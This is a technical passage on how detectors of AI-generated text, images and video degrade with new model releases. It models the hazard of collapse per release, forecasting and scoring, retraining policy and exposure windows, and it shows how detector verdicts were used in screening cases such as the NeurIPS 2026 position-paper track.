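Papers sometimes use the word "half-life" without measuring a rate. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose models on 18 programming problems, each with a human solution and one from each of seven code generators. Two of the dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, scored exactly 50% accuracy on every generator because they labelled almost everything as AI-made. Djire interprets this as a sign that their useful life had ended.

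The test did not track accuracy over time, so it could not measure a rate of decline. GPT-Sniffer's developers built it to recognise code written by ChatGPT, but it failed on ChatGPT's code as well as on other code, which a new generator cannot easily explain. A threshold that doesn't suit these short programs is at least as likely a cause, and a forecaster would need to rule it out before counting the failure as decay.

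### Hazard per release

In the scientific-abstract study, detectors mostly kept working from one release to the next, with sharp losses at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. A simple way to model this is to give every release the same probability of causing a collapse. This is the hazard per release, h. If releases were independent, the chance that a detector gets through n of them without a collapse would be:

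P(no collapse in n releases) = (1 − h)^n

Nakajima and Mizuno observed two collapses in 20 transitions, so the estimate of h is 10%. With so few collapses, the uncertainty is large. An exact 95% confidence interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, runs from about 1% to 32%. The table shows what this means for a detector's prospects:

| Releases | Chance of no collapse if h = 1.2% | If h = 10% | If h = 31.7% |
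|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 73% | 32% |
| 5 | 94% | 59% | 15% |
| 7 | 92% | 48% | 7% |
| 10 | 88% | 35% | 2% |

The median life is the number of releases by which the chance of a collapse reaches 50%. At a hazard of 10%, it is about seven releases. The interval allows a median life of anywhere from about two to 56 releases, so the record is consistent with both a detector that rarely needs attention and one that fails every few months.

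These figures describe a detector whose owner retrains it before each release on all the vendor's earlier models. "Life" means the time until the detector's first collapse, after which retraining can restore it. The figures do not apply to a frozen detector, whose training data fall further behind with every release. When detectors trained on a single earlier version were tested on later ones, they failed in 47 of 104 pairs. That rate, 45%, is much higher than 10%, though many of the pairs are several releases apart.

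The 20 transitions are also not independent. Three of them are to versions of GPT-5.6 released on the same day, and the detectors tested on those versions had been trained on the same earlier models. Counting the three as one release gives two collapses in 18, or 11%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 35%. Detectors collapsed in one of 13 transitions at OpenAI, one of three at Meta and none of four at Alibaba. These numbers are too small to estimate a separate hazard for each vendor. For Meta alone, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 91%.

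The hazard depends on where the failure line is set. At a 5% FPR, Muse-Glimmer was the only collapse, so the hazard is 5% and the median life is about 14 releases. Even that count is uncertain, because the TPR of 57.9% on GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across ten random splits of the data and may well have fallen below 50% in some of them. A stricter owner who needs a TPR of 90% at a 1% FPR would also have to count GPT-5.1, since the detector caught only 85.5% of its rewrites. There would then be at least three failures in 20, for a hazard of at least 15%.

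To convert releases into months, the forecaster also has to predict how often vendors will release models. OpenAI released three of the versions in the study in the year to 23 June 2025 and eight in the following year. Seven releases would take about two years and four months at the first pace but less than 11 months at the second. An owner whose detector covers several vendors has to add up their releases, which shortens the expected wait.

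No equally good estimate exists for images. If the two dips in AI-GenBench's eight tests are treated as collapses, the hazard is 25% per group of four generators, with an interval from 3% to 65%. That figure can't be converted into a hazard per release because Pellegrini and colleagues averaged each test over the whole group.

### How sudden collapses can look like gradual decay

The yearly model and the collapse model seem to contradict each other, but sudden losses can produce a smooth curve when someone averages over many detectors or generators. Imagine 1,000 frozen detectors, each with a TPR of 95% until some release defeats it and 5% from then on. At every release, a tenth of the remaining good detectors collapse. The average TPR after n releases is then 5% + 90% × 0.9^n:

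| Releases | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average TPR | 95% | 86% | 71% | 58% | 48% | 36% |

The average follows a perfect exponential curve, although no single detector declines gradually. After five releases, about 590 detectors still catch 95% of AI-made items, and the other 410 catch 5%. The average is 58%, so an owner who used it as a forecast would be wrong about every detector.

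The same thing can happen to one detector on a platform where people use many generators. Suppose the detector catches 75% of the images from older generators and 30% of those from newer ones, and neither rate changes. If the newer generators' share of the images grows from zero to 80%, the detector's overall TPR falls from 75% to 39%. RINE's measured TPR fell from 74.69% to 39.34%. That decline could therefore be due entirely to users moving, over several years, to generators whose images RINE catches much less often.

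If a detector's accuracy declines gradually, its owner can use a few quarterly measurements to predict when it will cross the failure line. If accuracy collapses suddenly, the detector can have excellent results until the day a new model comes out, so past scores give no warning. A platform may still be able to use an average curve to predict how much AI-made material it will catch in total, if it also forecasts how quickly people will switch to new generators.

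### Stating a forecast that can be wrong

A testable forecast needs a failure threshold, a horizon and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 27% chance that a detector's TPR at a 1% FPR will fall below 50% on at least one of a vendor's next three main models. A hazard of 10% per model gives this probability, since 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. A forecast such as "the detector should stay accurate for about a year" cannot be checked, because it does not define accuracy or give the probability of an earlier failure.

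A forecast horizon counted in releases suits the collapse model, but it should also have an end date in case the vendor stops releasing models or changes how it names them. The forecaster has to decide in advance which models count, whether the detector's owner may change the threshold, and who will produce the test items.

The probability should reflect uncertainty about the hazard as well as chance. A forecaster who publishes 27% should add that the hazards at the ends of the 95% interval would give about 4% and 68%. Vocabulary distance might eventually justify raising or lowering the probability for a particular release.

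### Back-testing

A forecaster can use a back-test to check a method without waiting years for results. They go back to an earlier date, make forecasts using only what was known then, and compare them with what happened next. The AI-GenBench procedure can serve as a back-test if the tester adds a forecast before measuring the score on each new window. For longer horizons, a useful variation from Epstein and colleagues is to train the detector on the first N generators and test it on the one k releases later.

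Test results vary even if the generators stay the same. In their follow-up work on AI-GenBench, Pellegrini and colleagues trained most detectors three times from different random starting points and reported the spread. They also resampled the test images 10,000 times to see how much the scores depended on which images were in the set. Both checks help a forecaster tell a real loss of accuracy from noise, but they do not show how different the next generator will be, which is usually the larger source of uncertainty.

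The later releases must also not influence the detector's design. Pellegrini and colleagues compared many designs by their average score on unseen generators and then combined the best choices. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but the combined design's score on those same generators is probably too high to serve as a forecast. A fair back-test would choose the design on earlier windows and keep the last few for a single final test.

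### Scoring probabilities

Counting correct predictions is a poor way to score forecasts of rare events. Someone who always predicted "no collapse" would have been right for 18 of the 20 releases in the text study and would have missed both of the ones that mattered. The Brier score is more informative. For each release, the scorer takes the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a collapse and 0 otherwise, and averages the squared differences:

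Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. In the long run, forecasters score best by giving the true probability rather than exaggerating.

The 20 releases are enough for a small back-test. In date order, the first eight ran from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Qwen3 in April 2025, and none caused a collapse. GPT-5 was the ninth and Muse-Glimmer the last. A forecaster working just before GPT-5 would have seen no failures in eight releases.

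Taken literally, that record would have given a hazard of 0%. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary release with a collapse and one without, which gives (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 10%. By coincidence, that is also the rate over all 20 releases. Another option was to treat new model generations and families separately from other releases. The record included two of them, Llama 4 and Qwen3, and six other releases, so the same correction would have given 25% for any later new generation or family and 12.5% for any other release. The table shows how these forecasts would have scored on the remaining 12 releases.

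| Forecast for each release | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.167 |
| Always 10% | 0.143 |
| 25% for a new generation or family, 12.5% for others | 0.107 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |

The forecast that uses model names did best, because both later collapses came with a new generation or family. But this is not a clean test, since the idea became attractive only after those collapses. In mid-2025, the record did not support it, because neither Llama 4 nor Qwen3 had hurt detector accuracy.

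Two events in the table, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, account for 94% of the total penalty for the constant 10% forecast. A different model from either vendor could have changed the ranking.

Telling good forecasts from mediocre ones takes far more releases than anyone has tested. If the true hazard is 10% and releases are independent, it would take about 36 releases to show that a forecast of 10% beats one of 30% by two standard errors, and almost 600 to show that it beats one of 5% by the same margin. For the next few years, scoring can identify badly wrong forecasts but can't determine whether the hazard is nearer 5% or 10%. Pooling results from several vendors and types of text would help, as long as the forecaster doesn't count closely related models as independent evidence.

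### One complete forecast

Imagine a scientific publisher that runs its own detector on submitted abstracts. It wants to know how likely the detector is to fail on a new model before the staff can retrain it. The publisher's forecast, dated 1 January 2027, could look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Detector | A text classifier, retrained after every main release by one vendor on all of that vendor's main models to date |
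| Test material | 400 abstracts published before ChatGPT, rewritten by the new model with a fixed prompt |
| Threshold | Set to flag 1% of 5,000 other human-written abstracts, without using the new model's text |
| Failure line | A measured TPR below 50% on release day, before retraining |
| Horizon | The vendor's next four main models, or those released by the end of 2028 if there are fewer |
| Models that count | Every main model separately, even if several come out on the same day; no lighter versions |
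| Probability | 34% that at least one of the four falls below the line |
| Range | 5% to 78%, from the 95% interval for the hazard |

The 34% is 1 − 0.9⁴, which assumes a 10% hazard at each of four releases. The forecast uses the same kind of text and the same rule for counting main model releases as the study that supplied the 10%, because changing either would require a separate hazard estimate. With 400 rewrites, a measured TPR near 50% has a margin of error of about five points, so the publisher should agree beforehand to judge the outcome by the measured value.

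The publisher may also want to know what to expect if there is no collapse. In all 18 past transitions without a collapse, release-day TPR was above 70%. A TPR of 70% at the next release would not count as a collapse, but it would be a reason to doubt that the old record still applies.

If all four releases pass without a collapse, the forecast's Brier score is 0.34² = 0.12. If at least one causes a collapse, the score is 0.66² = 0.44. A single score is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, so the publisher should also record the 10% forecast for each release and score those separately.

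The staff then include the new results in the next forecast. Four more releases without a collapse would make two collapses in 24 releases and lower the estimated hazard from 10% to 8.3%, while one collapse among the four would raise it to 12.5%. If the staff skip a retraining, they should withdraw the forecast, because the 10% comes from detectors that had trained on every earlier version from the same vendor.

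## Keeping a detector current

The publisher's forecast holds only if its staff keep retraining the detector. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend treating any benchmark accuracy as provisional and rechecking it at every model release, on older models as well as the new one.

### An upkeep procedure

For a text detector like the publisher's, the routine could look like this:

1. On release day, have the new model rewrite a fixed set of human abstracts, with the same prompt as in earlier rounds.
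2. Run the current detector on the rewrites at its existing threshold and note the TPR.
3. Retrain on text from the new model and all earlier ones, immediately if the TPR is below the failure line and at the next routine date if it isn't.
4. Set the new threshold on human abstracts that the detector did not train on.
5. Measure the TPR on every model the detector is supposed to cover, and the FPR on a further set of human-made items.
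6. Record the date, the detector version, the threshold and the result for each model.

A vendor's own test can't replace step 2, because a customer who screens abstracts needs the detection rate for abstracts. *Hitting a Moving Target* found that Pangram flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts, while the company reported around the same time that it caught 99.5% of that model's output. The paper suggests that text length and the choice of prompt may explain the difference, but it doesn't settle the question.

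Step 5 matters because retraining can fail without any obvious sign. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 230 detectors on all the rewrites available from growing sets of models. In 22 of them, the median TPR was below 50% on the models they had trained on. These failed detectors still flagged human abstracts at about the same rate as the others (1.16% against 1.14%), so an owner who rechecked only the FPR would have deployed a failed one.

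The human-made items also need replacing periodically, which is harder than sampling a new model. *Hitting a Moving Target* tested a widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written. Trained on text from 2010, the method attributed 2.3% of the sentences in human abstracts from that year to AI, but 15.1% of those in abstracts from 2020. An FPR measured on old text can therefore understate the rate on current writing. Text from before ChatGPT will keep getting older, and the paper identifies no way to get verified recent text except paying people to write it. Paid writing may differ from what people submit.

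### Covering many models at once

An owner who has text from every model can train a separate detector for each model and flag an item if any detector flags it, or train one pooled detector on all the text. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the two approaches on their 23 versions.

Separate detectors catch nearly everything, but their false positives add up. Each of the 23 had a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that at least one would flag a given human abstract would be 20.6% (1 − 0.99²³) if their errors were independent, and 1% if they all made the same errors. The measured rate was 11.9%, about what 13 independent detectors would produce, so the detectors share some of their errors. A journal using this screen would still wrongly flag about one human abstract in eight.

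The owner can avoid this by setting one threshold for the whole combination. Nakajima and Mizuno converted each detector's score for an abstract into a percentile of that detector's scores on human-written abstracts. They took the highest of the 23 percentiles as the abstract's score and set the threshold so that 1% of human-written abstracts exceeded it. This makes each detector much stricter. If the detectors' errors were independent, each would need an FPR of about 0.04%.

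| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median TPR over 23 versions | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, one threshold for the combination | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

At a similar FPR, the combination missed half as many of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as the pooled detector. It also did better on GPT-4 (99.9% against 94.4%) and Qwen2.5 (97.7% against 91.2%). The combination had an advantage, because its 23 detectors trained on 23 times as many rewrites in total. But when Nakajima and Mizuno trained the pooled detector on all of those rewrites, it missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's, with a range of 11% to 75% depending on how they split the data. They kept the training settings fixed, so better settings might have helped.

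The combination is also easier to extend, because the owner trains one new detector and leaves the others unchanged. But every abstract has to go through all the detectors, and each addition makes the shared threshold a little stricter for the older ones. Both designs still need retraining. Before the Muse-Glimmer detector was added, the other 22, with their separate thresholds, missed 17.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even while flagging about 11% of human abstracts.

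### What an update costs and recovers

Small text detectors need little computing time to train. Those in *Hitting a Moving Target* took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Training examples are often harder to get, especially for video, where a detector's owner may have to collect fakes in circulation without access to the software that made them.

Richings and colleagues measured how many examples a video detector needs. They fine-tuned their frame classifier on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the DeepSpeak 2.0 training data. They chose the subsets by person because each of the roughly 200 people appears in dozens of videos. The old detector was a better starting point than a general image network only until the new data covered about 100 people. An owner could therefore fine-tune the old detector as soon as the first fakes turn up, then replace it with one trained from a general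 image network when the collection is large enough. This threshold may differ for other material.

Image detectors need far more computing, so researchers have looked for ways to update them without repeating all the earlier training. Training only on new material takes less computing, but the detector tends to lose accuracy on older generators. Continual learning is meant to prevent this, for example by mixing in stored older examples (replay) or by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for detecting older fakes.

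Fontana and colleagues report that with continual learning, all the monthly updates in an 80-month simulation together took about 1/155 of the computing time of a single full retraining. Most of the saving comes from using less data. Full retraining processed 9.6 million samples, 150 times the combined total of 64,000 for the largest monthly updates.

With 50 batches a month and the best update method for each network, AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.932 for ViT-Tiny and from 0.871 to 0.852 for MobileNetV4. For ViT-Tiny, the next best of the eight methods reached only 0.818, so an owner who had to choose a method in advance could easily have lost five times as much. With 10 batches a month, the best scores were 0.704 for ViT-Tiny and 0.765 for MobileNetV4.

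Pellegrini and colleagues found a less extreme compromise in their follow-up work on AI-GenBench. Their best replay method uses all of a generator's images when it is new, half of them one window later, a third after that, and so on. Over eight updates, it needed on average 43% as much computing as full retraining, and AUROC on the next, unseen window was 0.91 points lower (on a scale of 100). The saving in computing grew with the archive, from 25% at the first update to 74% at the eighth.

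Training on new images plus a few stored examples, a method called replay, preserved most of the accuracy on older generators. For DINOv2, AUROC on past windows was 0.993 with full retraining, 0.987 with replay and 0.962 with new images alone. The drop was larger for the smaller ResNet-50, which scored 0.920, 0.896 and 0.821 respectively.

In these tests, detectors restarted from a general image network scored 1.8 to 4.9 points lower than those that continued from the previous detector, which seems to contradict the DeepSpeak result. However, the restarted detectors trained on the accumulated images once, while the continued ones had already trained on the older images in earlier rounds. Longer training by itself raised AUROC by an average of 3.6 points in the same study, so the extra training could account for most of the difference.

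### Adapting without labelled examples

All of these updates require examples that the owner knows to be AI-made. Test-time adaptation instead uses the unlabelled items that people submit. The main method in *Hitting a Moving Target* trains a classifier to accept known human texts as human while accepting as few as possible of a batch of new submissions. Human submissions resemble the known human texts, so a good classifier has to accept them too and can reject only the AI-made ones. In practice, the method alternates between estimating how much of the batch is human and retraining the classifier using that estimate.

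On single sentences from models absent from the labelled data, the adapted detectors caught about as much AI writing as detectors trained on text from those models, and sometimes more. The paper also reports a reversed version of the method, which treats AI text as the known class to cope with changes in human writing. This version correctly recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020, avoiding nearly all of the ordinary detector's decline, but it was worse at catching AI text.

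These results don't yet show that a journal could use the method. Accepting 90% of human sentences means wrongly flagging one in ten, far more than a 1% FPR allows. The method also needs a batch that already contains the new model's text, so it can't help with the first few submissions. If the human submissions differ from the known human texts, for instance by coming from another field, the classifier may reject them as well. An author's verdict could also depend on what other people submitted that week.

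When the text model is public, the detector's owner can usually generate labelled examples within hours, which makes ordinary retraining the safer choice. Adaptation is more useful when the owner can't access the generator or when human writing has changed. Even then, the owner needs some labelled items to check the result.

### Dated updates of a commercial detector

Few companies have published results for successive versions of a product on the same test items. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, do so for BitMind, the deepfake-detection company where they both work. BitMind runs an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for supplying new AI-generated media and others for submitting detectors. The company builds its product from the winning detectors and freezes a dated version for release. Miyachi and Uys ran three versions of each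 detector on fixed sets of media from recent generators, such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 for video, with matching real items:

| Version | AUROC, images | AUROC, video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version was not trained on media from the generators in the test. Later versions were trained on media from the same generator families, though not on the test items. The table therefore shows how much accuracy the updates recovered, not how well any version would detect media from the next generator. The versions may also differ in design, so new data may not explain the whole gain.

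In a second test, which comes closer to a forecast, Miyachi and Uys ran the April versions on media that participants generated over three weeks in June and July 2026, more than two months after the versions were frozen. The image detector caught 92.9%, 92.0% and 91.7% of the fakes in successive weeks, and the video detector caught 78.9%, 80.5% and 81.4%. Three weeks is too short to show a trend, and the FPR can't be calculated because the sample had no real items. Running the November version on the same media would have shown how much the updates contributed.

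The company evaluated its own product and has not published the detectors' weights, but it did release its test software and says outsiders can check the exact April version through its service. Miyachi and Uys also report that on Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April version caught only 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos at a 1% FPR, although its AUROCs were 0.915 and 0.822. They give no TPR at a fixed FPR for the earlier versions, so a customer with a strict threshold can't tell how much the updates would have helped.

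New media enter the competition within hours, but the three versions of the image detector were released 65 and 94 days apart. Customers benefit from fresh data only when the company releases the next version.

### The exposure window

From the length of the exposure window, an owner can estimate the expected number of days a year with poor coverage of a vendor's newest model:

days of poor coverage = releases per year × hazard per release × days to redeploy

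OpenAI released 14 of the versions in Nakajima and Mizuno's study over about 38 months, or 4.4 a year. With the 10% hazard per release estimated above and 60 days to redeploy, a detector would spend about 26 days a year awaiting redeployment (4.4 × 0.10 × 60). Counting the three versions of GPT-5.6 as one release lowers the number of releases but raises the hazard, so the total is still about 25 days. The uncertainty in the hazard matters far more, since its 95% interval gives a range of 3 to 84 days.

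The 26 days are a long-run average, and few individual years would be close to it. At these rates, about 63% of years would have no collapse, and a year with one collapse would have 60 bad days. For all three vendors in the study, which together make 7.3 releases a year, the average would be 44 days, some of which might overlap.

Halving any of the three terms halves the result, so the owner should cut whichever is easiest to reduce. The owner can't control how often vendors release models. Lowering the hazard would require a detector that works better on unfamiliar models, and more training data has not helped much so far. A pooled detector trained on every available rewrite by the 11 models before GPT-5 caught only 35.6% of GPT-5's rewrites.

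Suppose a detector's owner retrains it every three months and needs two weeks to prepare, check and deploy the new version. A model released at a random point in that cycle comes out, on average, about 45 days before the next retraining, so the delay between its release and the updated detector is about 60 days. Testing the detector on release day, and starting to retrain immediately if it fails, cuts the delay to the two weeks of work.

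| Days to redeploy | Expected days of poor coverage a year |
|---|---|
| 70 (roughly Pangram's delay for GPT-5.4) | 31 |
| 60 | 26 |
| 28 (roughly Pangram's delay for Claude Opus 4.7) | 12 |
| 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 |

The Pangram rows only illustrate the effect of the delay, because the 10% hazard comes from other detectors. An owner who saves the items screened during the window can also run them through the updated detector. This shows how many items the old detector missed, though it doesn't undo decisions already made.

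### Retraining by calendar or after a failed test

Research on other kinds of classifier is mixed on whether to retrain on a schedule or wait for signs of a problem. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated streams of data in which the correct answers changed suddenly, gradually or back and forth. Each classifier could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old version stayed in use until the new one was ready. Some classifiers retrained at regular intervals, and others retrained when their recent error rate passed a limit or a statistical test detected a change in it.

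For classifiers that stayed frozen between retrainings, retraining on a regular schedule beat triggered retraining after both sudden and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data. Triggered retraining did better only when the data kept switching back and forth. The error-limit trigger often reacted to noise and used up the allowed retrainings before the real change came, while the statistical-test trigger tended to miss gradual changes. On credit-card-style transaction data with 3.5% fraud, the statistical test used all its allowed retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

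*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes Amazon's own monitoring product, reports the opposite result from an artificial test. Retraining in response to errors gave a better trade-off between the number of retrainings and the size of the errors than retraining at regular intervals did. Which approach works better evidently depends on how the data change and how noisy the retraining trigger is.

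Neither result carries over directly to AI-output detectors. The triggers in Dasari's simulations needed the right answer for every item immediately after it was classified, and a journal rarely finds out whether AI wrote an abstract. But the owner of a detector knows when a new model comes out and can then test the detector on labelled items. A detector with a true TPR of 90% would almost never score below 80% on 400 rewrites, so a trigger set at 80% would cause few false alarms. Vocabulary distance could also serve as a trigger, though it has not yet predicted a collapse in advance.

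A detector that fails a test does not always need immediate retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) notes that retraining may bring little benefit if the data have changed only in areas that users seldom ask about. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) bases the best schedule on the cost of retraining, the harm from mistakes and the model's future performance. For example, a journal might receive 1,000 submissions a month, 5% of them written with a new model, and have 45 days until its next routine retraining. Waiting would mean about 51 extra misses if the detector's TPR on that model's text has dropped from 95% to 27%, but only seven or eight if it has dropped to 85%.

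It is safer to retrain after every main release, using the release-day test to decide how quickly, than to save money by retraining only after failures. Skipping the releases that cause no trouble would leave the detector's training data further behind each time, and the hazard would probably rise above 10%.

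## Deciding what monitoring can rest on a detector

Even with good upkeep, there will be days when a detector misses most of a new model's output while people still use its verdicts. The harm from this fall in TPR differs for an editor judging single papers, a researcher estimating how much AI content circulates, and a developer removing AI text from training data.

### Judging single items

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, 800 written by people and 200 by one AI model. The table applies error rates from Nakajima and Mizuno for Pangram 3.3.2 and their own detectors trained only on past versions.

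| Detector and model | TPR, FPR | AI abstracts flagged | Human abstracts flagged | AI share of flagged abstracts | AI share of unflagged abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own detector, typical release | 95%, 1% | 190 | 8 | 96% | 1% |
| Own detector, GPT-5 | 26.6%, 1% | 53 | 8 | 87% | 16% |
| Own detector, Muse-Glimmer | 3.8%, 1% | 7.6 | 8 | 49% | 20% |
| Pangram, GPT-5 | 93.5%, 0.02% | 187 | 0.2 | 99.9% | 2% |
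| Pangram, Muse-Glimmer | 20.3%, 0.02% | 41 | 0.2 | 99.6% | 17% |

Without a detector, the editor would give every abstract a 20% chance of being AI-written. After a collapse like the one at GPT-5, a flag is still strong evidence, but an abstract without a flag has a 16% chance of being AI-written, only slightly below the 20% without a detector. After the collapse at Muse-Glimmer, a flag is wrong about half the time and the absence of one provides no information.

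Pangram's flags stay almost conclusive in both cases, although the detector misses four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Even if its true FPR were 0.11%, the upper end of the confidence interval, 98% of the abstracts it flags in the last row would be AI-written. A very low FPR can therefore keep flags reliable when the detection rate collapses, but it doesn't make the absence of a flag more informative.

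A flag multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by TPR / FPR, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). When the TPR falls from 95% to 26.6% at a 1% FPR, the multiplier for a flag falls from 95 to about 27, which is still large. The multiplier for no flag rises from 0.05 to 0.74, so the absence of a flag lowers the odds by about 26% instead of 95%.

The share of abstracts that are AI-written matters just as much. If only 20 of the 1,000 abstracts were AI-written, a third of the flags would be false on a typical release (9.8 false and 19 true), and 93% would be false after the Muse-Glimmer collapse.

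Detectors for images and video start with much higher error rates. Suppose that 10% of the images in the X posts that Chrysidis and colleagues studied were AI-generated. A flag from RINE would have raised the chance that an image was AI-generated from 10% to 21% with its early 2023 TPR, and to 12.5% with its late 2025 TPR. Now suppose a newsroom has a video that seems equally likely to be real or fake. With the error rates of the best commercial video model in Chandra and colleagues' test, a flag would raise the chance of a fake from 50% to 79%, and no flag would lower it to 23%. Neither result is enough to decide whether to publish.

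### The NeurIPS screening

NeurIPS had to make decisions like these in 2026 for its position-paper track, which allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes to the text. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains how the organisers came to reject 178 papers, 18.4% of the track.

Pangram 3.3.2 divides each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags every window that scores above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a score of 100% means the detector found AI writing in every window, not that AI wrote every word. Of the 969 submissions it checked, 273 scored 100%.

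The organisers found this surprisingly high and looked for reasons to doubt it. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 edition of FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, which predate ChatGPT. None scored 50% or more. They also had GPT-5.5 edit or replace excerpts from ten of those papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the excerpts that were proofread or lightly copy-edited, but it flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan.

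The detector can also flag a large window when AI wrote only part of it, so the organisers repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows made the test more cautious but also less sensitive. The organisers had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and all ten scored 100% with the large windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones.

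The final decisions combined the score with other information:

| Decision | Score | Other grounds | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Reject | 80% or more | An author with several solo papers, or with another rejected paper | 79 |
| Reject | 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 |
| Ask for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

For the 123 papers, authors could submit a version history showing the text before and after their use of AI. Authors normally could not appeal the 178 rejections.

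There is good evidence that most of the flags were right. The 159 control papers alone would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2%, or about 18 false flags if people had written all 969 submissions. But Nakajima and Mizuno's larger test of the same version found one false flag in 5,000 abstracts, and most of the rejected papers had to meet a higher threshold than the 50% used for the control papers.

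The 22 rejections at the lowest threshold have the weakest support. People who wrote their own paper would also declare that they had not used AI, so the declaration does little to show that the flag is right, though it makes the offence more serious if it is.

The 18.4% figure is also not an estimate of how many authors broke the rule, because the thresholds were deliberately strict and Pangram misses some models' text far more often than others'. Two authors who broke the rule in the same way could have had different outcomes because they used different models.

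### When false flags fall on some writers more than others

An average FPR can hide large differences between groups of writers. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research which found that detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often, and that professional editing changed the FPR for the same manuscript. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found considerable false positives on social media posts, and that detectors flagged liberal political posts more often than conservative ones.

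Suppose four-fifths of a journal's authors face an FPR of 0.5% and the remaining fifth face 3%. The average is 1%, so the detector meets its target. If 20% of the abstracts in each group are AI-written and the TPR is 95%, 98% of flags are correct in the larger group and 89% in the smaller one. If the TPR then falls to 26.6%, those figures drop to 93% and 69%. Ageing thus makes an existing bias worse even when no group's FPR changes, because the number of correct flags falls while the number of false ones stays the same.

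An owner can find out whether the false positive rate (FPR) differs between groups only by measuring it separately for each large group. Ruling out an FPR of 1% takes at least 300 human-written texts per group.

### Measuring how much AI content circulates

A detector that is too inaccurate for single items can still measure the AI share of a large collection, provided that its error rates are known. The flagged share is the true share times the TPR, plus the human share times the FPR. Solving for the true share gives:

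true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The invented example below uses rates close to RINE's on the X images. The true share doubles while the TPR falls.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True AI share | 10% | 20% |
| TPR | 75% | 40% |
| FPR | 30% | 30% |
| Flagged share | 34.5% | 32% |
| Estimate using a TPR of 75% | 10% | 4% |
| Estimate using the current TPR | 10% | 20% |

The flagged share falls even though the amount of AI content has doubled. Correcting the share with the old TPR makes the error worse and leads to a confident report that AI content has dropped by more than half. As a detector ages, it misses individual AI-written items and can also reverse the direction of a measured trend.

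Knowing the current TPR is necessary but may not be enough. The formula divides by the separation, so a smaller separation magnifies every other error. With a separation of 0.10 and a random sample of 10,000 images, the later estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The same flagged share would imply an AI share of 11% if the true FPR were 31% instead of 30%, and 27% if it were 29%.

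The TPR also has to be an average over the generators in actual use, and nobody knows that average exactly. One option is to show this uncertainty by reporting a range instead of a single number. If a tester has measured TPRs between 40% and 75% on the current generators, a flagged share of 32% means that between 4% and 20% of the images are AI-made. Another option is to have people establish the origin of a small random sample of the images by other means and check the estimate against the results.

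When a detector's FPR is very low, the share of texts it flags is roughly a lower bound on the true AI-generated share. Pangram labelled 15,899 peer reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, 21% of the total, as fully AI-generated. It checked for false positives on reviews from 2022, which can confirm the FPR but not the TPR. If false positives are negligible, the true share is 21% divided by the TPR, which would be 23% at a TPR of 90% and 30% at a TPR of 70%.

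Running the same version of a detector on material from several years helps with comparisons over time. Using Pangram 3.3.2 with the large windows, NeurIPS found that the share of position papers scoring at least 90% rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026. A detector update cannot have caused that rise. Some of it could have come from a higher TPR on the models popular in 2026, but this could hardly explain the whole rise, since the TPR would have had to more than triple.

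#### Word frequencies

Researchers also estimate AI use across scientific papers from how often certain words appear, without judging any single paper. Nakajima and Mizuno cite two such estimates for 2024: at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts, and up to 22% of computer science papers by September.

A marker word is in effect a very weak detector, so the same formula applies. If a word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of a popular model's abstracts and 3% of all abstracts in a given year, the estimated AI share for that year is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. If a new model that uses the word in only 3% of its abstracts then replaces the old one, and the true share stays at 20%, the word will appear in 1.4% of all abstracts and the estimate will fall to 4%.

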